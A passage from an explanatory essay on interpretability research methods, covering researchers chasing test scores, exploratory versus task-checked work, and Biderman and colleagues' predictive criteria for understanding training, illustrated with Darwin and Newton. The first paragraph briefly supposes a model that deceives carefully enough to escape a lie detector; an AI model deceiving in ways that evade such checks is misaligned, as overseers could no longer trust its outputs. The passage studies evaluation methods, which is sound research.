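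Researchers can also end up aiming for a good test score instead of what the test was meant to measure. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly writes that it is about to lie. It would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss careful deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more broadly that researchers who must outscore simpler methods will keep whatever scores higher, whether or not it helps them understand the network.

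According to the DeepMind post, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores freely until it works out what is going on, and Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at this, but advises most researchers to limit their exploration time and then show that their insight helps with some task. In both approaches, curiosity and a sense of understanding guide the search, and a test comes at the end.

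Biderman and colleagues want a stricter test of a different kind of understanding, the ability to explain why training produces a behaviour. They propose three signs of progress: predicting a model's properties from how it will be trained, changing course during training when something goes wrong, and designing training to produce a chosen result. They admire Charles Darwin's prediction about an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long. Darwin reasoned that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach the nectar, and naturalists found it more than four decades later. Darwin had also called his explanation of the origin of species "so satisfactory", but the discovery of the moth is much better evidence of his understanding than his satisfaction is.

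Biderman and colleagues add that these abilities are necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Someone could predict a model's properties by fitting a curve to past results, without knowing why the curve has that shape. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes a case from the 1690s, when someone asked Isaac Newton which of three results with dice was the most likely. Newton calculated the right answer but gave a faulty reason for it. The original question could not have exposed the mistake, but a test on a slightly different version of the problem would have, because his reasoning would have led to a wrong answer.
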